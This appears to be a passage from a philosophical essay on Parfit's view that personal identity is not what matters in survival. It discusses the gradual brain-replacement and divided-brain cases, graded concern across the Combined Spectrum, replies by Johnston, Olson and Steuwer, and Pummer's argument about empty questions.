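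Parfit tests the argument with a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons can replace them with healthy copies over a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of the brain and inserting copies of that part, or they can remove the whole brain before inserting any copies. The patient ends up with the same new cells and the same psychology either way. But his brain continues to exist only if the surgeons work gradually, as a ship does when its planks are replaced a few at a time. Someone who thinks that people survive only if their brains do must therefore say that the patient lives through one procedure and dies in the other. Parfit doesn't believe that the order of removing and inserting can matter so much, and he concludes that the patient has no reason to fear death if it would consist in nothing more than that.

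Another of Parfit's cases involves no unclear degrees. Each half of a patient's brain can support his whole psychology, and surgeons transplant the halves into two different bodies. Two people wake up, and each is related to the patient just as a single survivor would be if the surgeons had destroyed the other half. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. But it is hard to see what he has lost. Parfit compares this to a community where every child has a twin and where being an only child causes psychological damage, so parents think it vital for a child to have a twin. When some mothers start to have triplets, those children have no twins, but none of them is worse off, because each has two siblings.

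### From all or nothing to more or less

The cases in the Combined Spectrum can be numbered from 0 to 100 by the percentage of the patient's cells that the surgeons replace, and his psychological connections are assumed to decline at the same rate. If he cares only about whether he survives, all the cases in which he does are equally good, and all the others are equally bad. If he also believes that a few cells can't determine whether he survives, he is indifferent between neighbouring cases but much prefers case 0 to case 100. His preferences then violate transitivity, just as the flat-hunter's did.

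The patient could draw an arbitrary line at case 50. Parfit doesn't object to this as a way of speaking, but he says it is clearly irrational to think that the case just before the line is about as good as ordinary survival and the case just after it is about as bad as ordinary death. The line gives the patient a consistent ordering, but no reason to care which side of it he is on.

If he cares about the connections instead, case 30 is slightly better than case 31, which is slightly better than case 32, and so on. This ordering is complete and transitive, and no single step makes a large difference. As Gustafsson summarises the reasoning in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, the patient in the middle of the spectrum seems to have what matters only to a limited degree, but identity can't hold to a limited degree.

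The ordering of the cases isn't enough to settle choices between gambles. Suppose the patient can have either case 40 or a coin toss between case 0 and case 100. If his concern is proportional to the share of connections that remain, case 40 is worth 0.6 and the coin toss 0.5. If it is proportional to the square of that share, case 40 is worth 0.36 and the toss is still 0.5. He would choose case 40 under the first rule and the toss under the second, even though both rules rank the cases in the same order.

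The row is also unusually simple because all the connections weaken together. Another operation might keep his memories but change his character, or the reverse. To compare those two operations, he would have to decide how to weigh memories against character traits, which is as unsettled as how many minutes of sleep an interruption is worth.

Graded concern would also affect ordinary lives. In his earlier essay *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, Parfit points out that fewer of a person's present hopes, plans and loves will survive into his distant future than into next year. If what matters comes in degrees, it isn't irrational for him to care less about that distant future, even though it is just as much his own.

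The idea is hardest to accept when it involves pain. Suppose the person who wakes up in case 50 will be in agony. The patient wants to know whether he will feel it, and it seems to make no sense to say that he partly will. On the graded view, he should be perhaps half as worried as usual. Parfit admits that this is hard to believe, but thinks the reason is that people still imagine a deep further fact even after they have rejected souls.

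### Replies to Parfit

The philosopher Mark Johnston rejects the premise that only the underlying facts can matter in themselves. If materialism is true, every fact consists in facts about fundamental particles. Particles don't matter in themselves, so the premise would imply that nothing matters. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* illustrates Johnston's alternative with a painting, which can be valuable in itself even though its paint and canvas aren't.

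Parfit replies that he meant the premise to apply only when the relation between the facts is partly conceptual. Someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill learns nothing more by hearing that the hill has a copse. But someone who knew how every particle in a person's body moved couldn't work out everything else about that person just by understanding the words. Johnston answers that reductionism isn't a conceptual truth, because Parfit relies on evidence that there are no souls. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* accepts this answer, but Parfit may need only the weaker claim that once the patient knows there are no souls, the rest is a matter of concepts.

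Johnston also defends a position he calls minimalism, which is summarised in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020). On this view, people's practices may suggest a metaphysical picture, but their justification doesn't depend on whether that picture is true. The patient's concern for his future therefore doesn't need a deep fact to justify it, and he has no reason to give it up when he learns that there isn't one.

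A minimalist can also admit that some cases have no answer. Johnston told The ORB that people apply terms using rough criteria that work in the ordinary range of cases, rather than by grasping necessary and sufficient conditions. If "same person" works like this, it is unsurprising that the patient's concern gives him no guidance about case 50, and that is no reason to abandon it in everyday life. This seems a good defence of ordinary self-concern, but it doesn't give him a utility function over the whole spectrum, because he can rank clear survival above clear death but not all the cases in between.

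Olson argues in *Parfit's Metaphysics and What Matters in Survival* that Parfit's conclusions don't follow from reductionism, but depend on a much more contentious assumption that Parfit never mentions. This is "a capacious ontology of material things", roughly the view that a great many overlapping material things exist. The number of things might matter because, if "he survives" and "he dies" describe case 50 equally well, there presumably has to be one thing that lasts through the operation and another that doesn't, so that "he" could refer to either. Someone who thinks there is only one candidate, such as a living animal, can deny that the choice between the two descriptions is merely verbal. Olson adds that the assumption weakens Parfit's claim that identity is unimportant. Noonan (2024), in *The Fission Argument for The Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*, goes further and argues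 that no version of the divided-brain argument could establish that claim.

Steuwer accepts Parfit's views on identity and self-concern for the sake of argument, but denies that they change moral theory. A common objection to utilitarianism is that it lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, as if both were parts of a single life. Parfit thought reductionism weakens this objection, because if the unity of a life is less deep than people believe, the parts of one life are in some ways like different lives.

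Steuwer replies that this follows only if connectedness is an important part of what matters, because continuity doesn't fade with time. Suppose a woman learns that someone will torture her after she has developed Alzheimer's disease. Fewer memories and plans will connect her to the victim than if she stayed healthy, but she has just as much reason to be horrified. She may also dread losing her memories, but that is a different kind of concern, just as parents can badly want a child to succeed without loving the child any less if it fails.

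The example is persuasive, but relying on continuity brings back the threshold problem, because each link in a chain of continuity must be strong enough. Parfit counts a link as strong enough if the connections over a day number at least half of those that hold over every day in nearly every actual life. Gustafsson agrees with the philosopher Anthony Brueckner that it is hard to see why this number would be special. If only continuity mattered, an operation that left 51% of the usual connections would be about as good as ordinary survival, and one that left 49% would be about as bad as death. Parfit's graded ordering therefore depends on giving connectedness a good deal of weight.

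### When an unsettled comparison isn't empty

The idea of an empty question may seem reassuring to anyone with gaps in her preferences. The flat-hunter can't say whether flat 50 or flat 70 is better, but she knows the fixtures and rent of both. Perhaps she has nothing left to find out, so the gap is harmless.

Pummer argues that this kind of answer works for some sorites series but not for "better than". If it is unclear whether a man is rich, we can still know how many pennies he has, and "rich" and "not rich" are two ways to describe the same bank balance. The answer also works for heaps and for whether a country is the same one as before. It is more controversial for persons and consciousness. If a doctor anaesthetises a patient very gradually, it seems that at each moment the patient either has some experience or has none.

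To test "better than", Pummer compares two series with the same structure. One starts with ten billion grains of sand in a perfect cone. At each step the sand lies slightly flatter, and Pummer asks whether any number of grains in that arrangement would be "heapier" than the original cone. At some point there may be no answer, but this isn't very puzzling, because whether a collection is heapier can just be a matter of whether its arrangement is close enough to a cone.

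The other case is the series of populations in which everyone's life gets slightly worse at each step. At each step, we can ask whether any number of people with such lives would be better than the original population of ten billion. Pummer thinks the answer can't just consist in whether their quality of life is close enough to that of the original population, because "better" and "not better" are two different ways for things to be. If we chose an arbitrary definition of "close enough", we would know how to use the words, but we would be just as puzzled about which population was better.

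The answer may still be indeterminate. It may be unsettled today whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, but a battle and a quiet day are still different outcomes. Likewise, it can be unsettled whether one population is better than another, even though the two answers describe different possibilities. Pummer's argument depends on the view that "better" is about more than how we choose to classify populations. Someone who thinks that "better" only expresses people's attitudes might not accept the argument.

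The argument is also about what is better, and people's preferences may work differently. The flat-hunter may have changed her mind twice between flats 50 and 70, and been ready to sign for either on different days. The question of what she already prefers may then be empty, because "she slightly prefers flat 50" and "she has no settled preference" could be two descriptions of the same habits and moods.

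The question of which flat to rent isn't empty, because in one she would pay 60 euros a month more and live with different fixtures. Even if she stops worrying about what she "really" prefers, she still has to choose, and a series of arbitrary choices can leave her worse off by her own standards. An unsettled preference is harmless only when little depends on how she resolves it. Similarly, the patient may decide that it is an empty question whether the person in case 50 would be him. But if he can avoid that operation by accepting a painful treatment that would certainly preserve him, he still has to decide how much pain to accept.

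### What is special about being the same person

Parfit's argument is strongest when two cases are almost the same apart from the category, as with the two ways of replacing a brain. Someone who cares enormously about that difference can be accused of caring about a label or a threshold. The argument gives much less reason to stop caring about the difference between the two ends of the spectrum. A patient can prefer case 0 to case 100 without being confused about words, because in case 100 he would lose all his memories, plans and relationships.

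The same is true of other categories. One door handle hardly matters on its own, but the whole arrangement of a flat may still matter, and "tasteful" may be the best description anyone has of what is good about it. Even if only the underlying facts matter, they can matter in combination.

Personal identity also differs from "tasteful" and "restful" because people feel that every future person must be either themselves or someone else, while they don't usually feel that every flat must be either tasteful or not. Many of them are therefore relying on a belief about the world that could be false, such as a belief in souls. Accepting borderline cases of identity would mean giving up that belief, which may change what they care about, whereas accepting that some flats are borderline doesn't require giving up any such belief.

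The divided-brain case also differs from the case of tasteful flats, because any number of flats can be tasteful but the patient can't be two people. His concern for being the same person would therefore be open to objection even if "same person" had a sharp boundary.

Identity also affects whose good the numbers measure. The flat-hunter can assume that she will be the one living in either flat, but the patient has to decide how far the later person's pleasures and pains count as his own. He needs a view about survival before he can work out how good each operation would be for him, so he can't add survival afterwards as a separate item.
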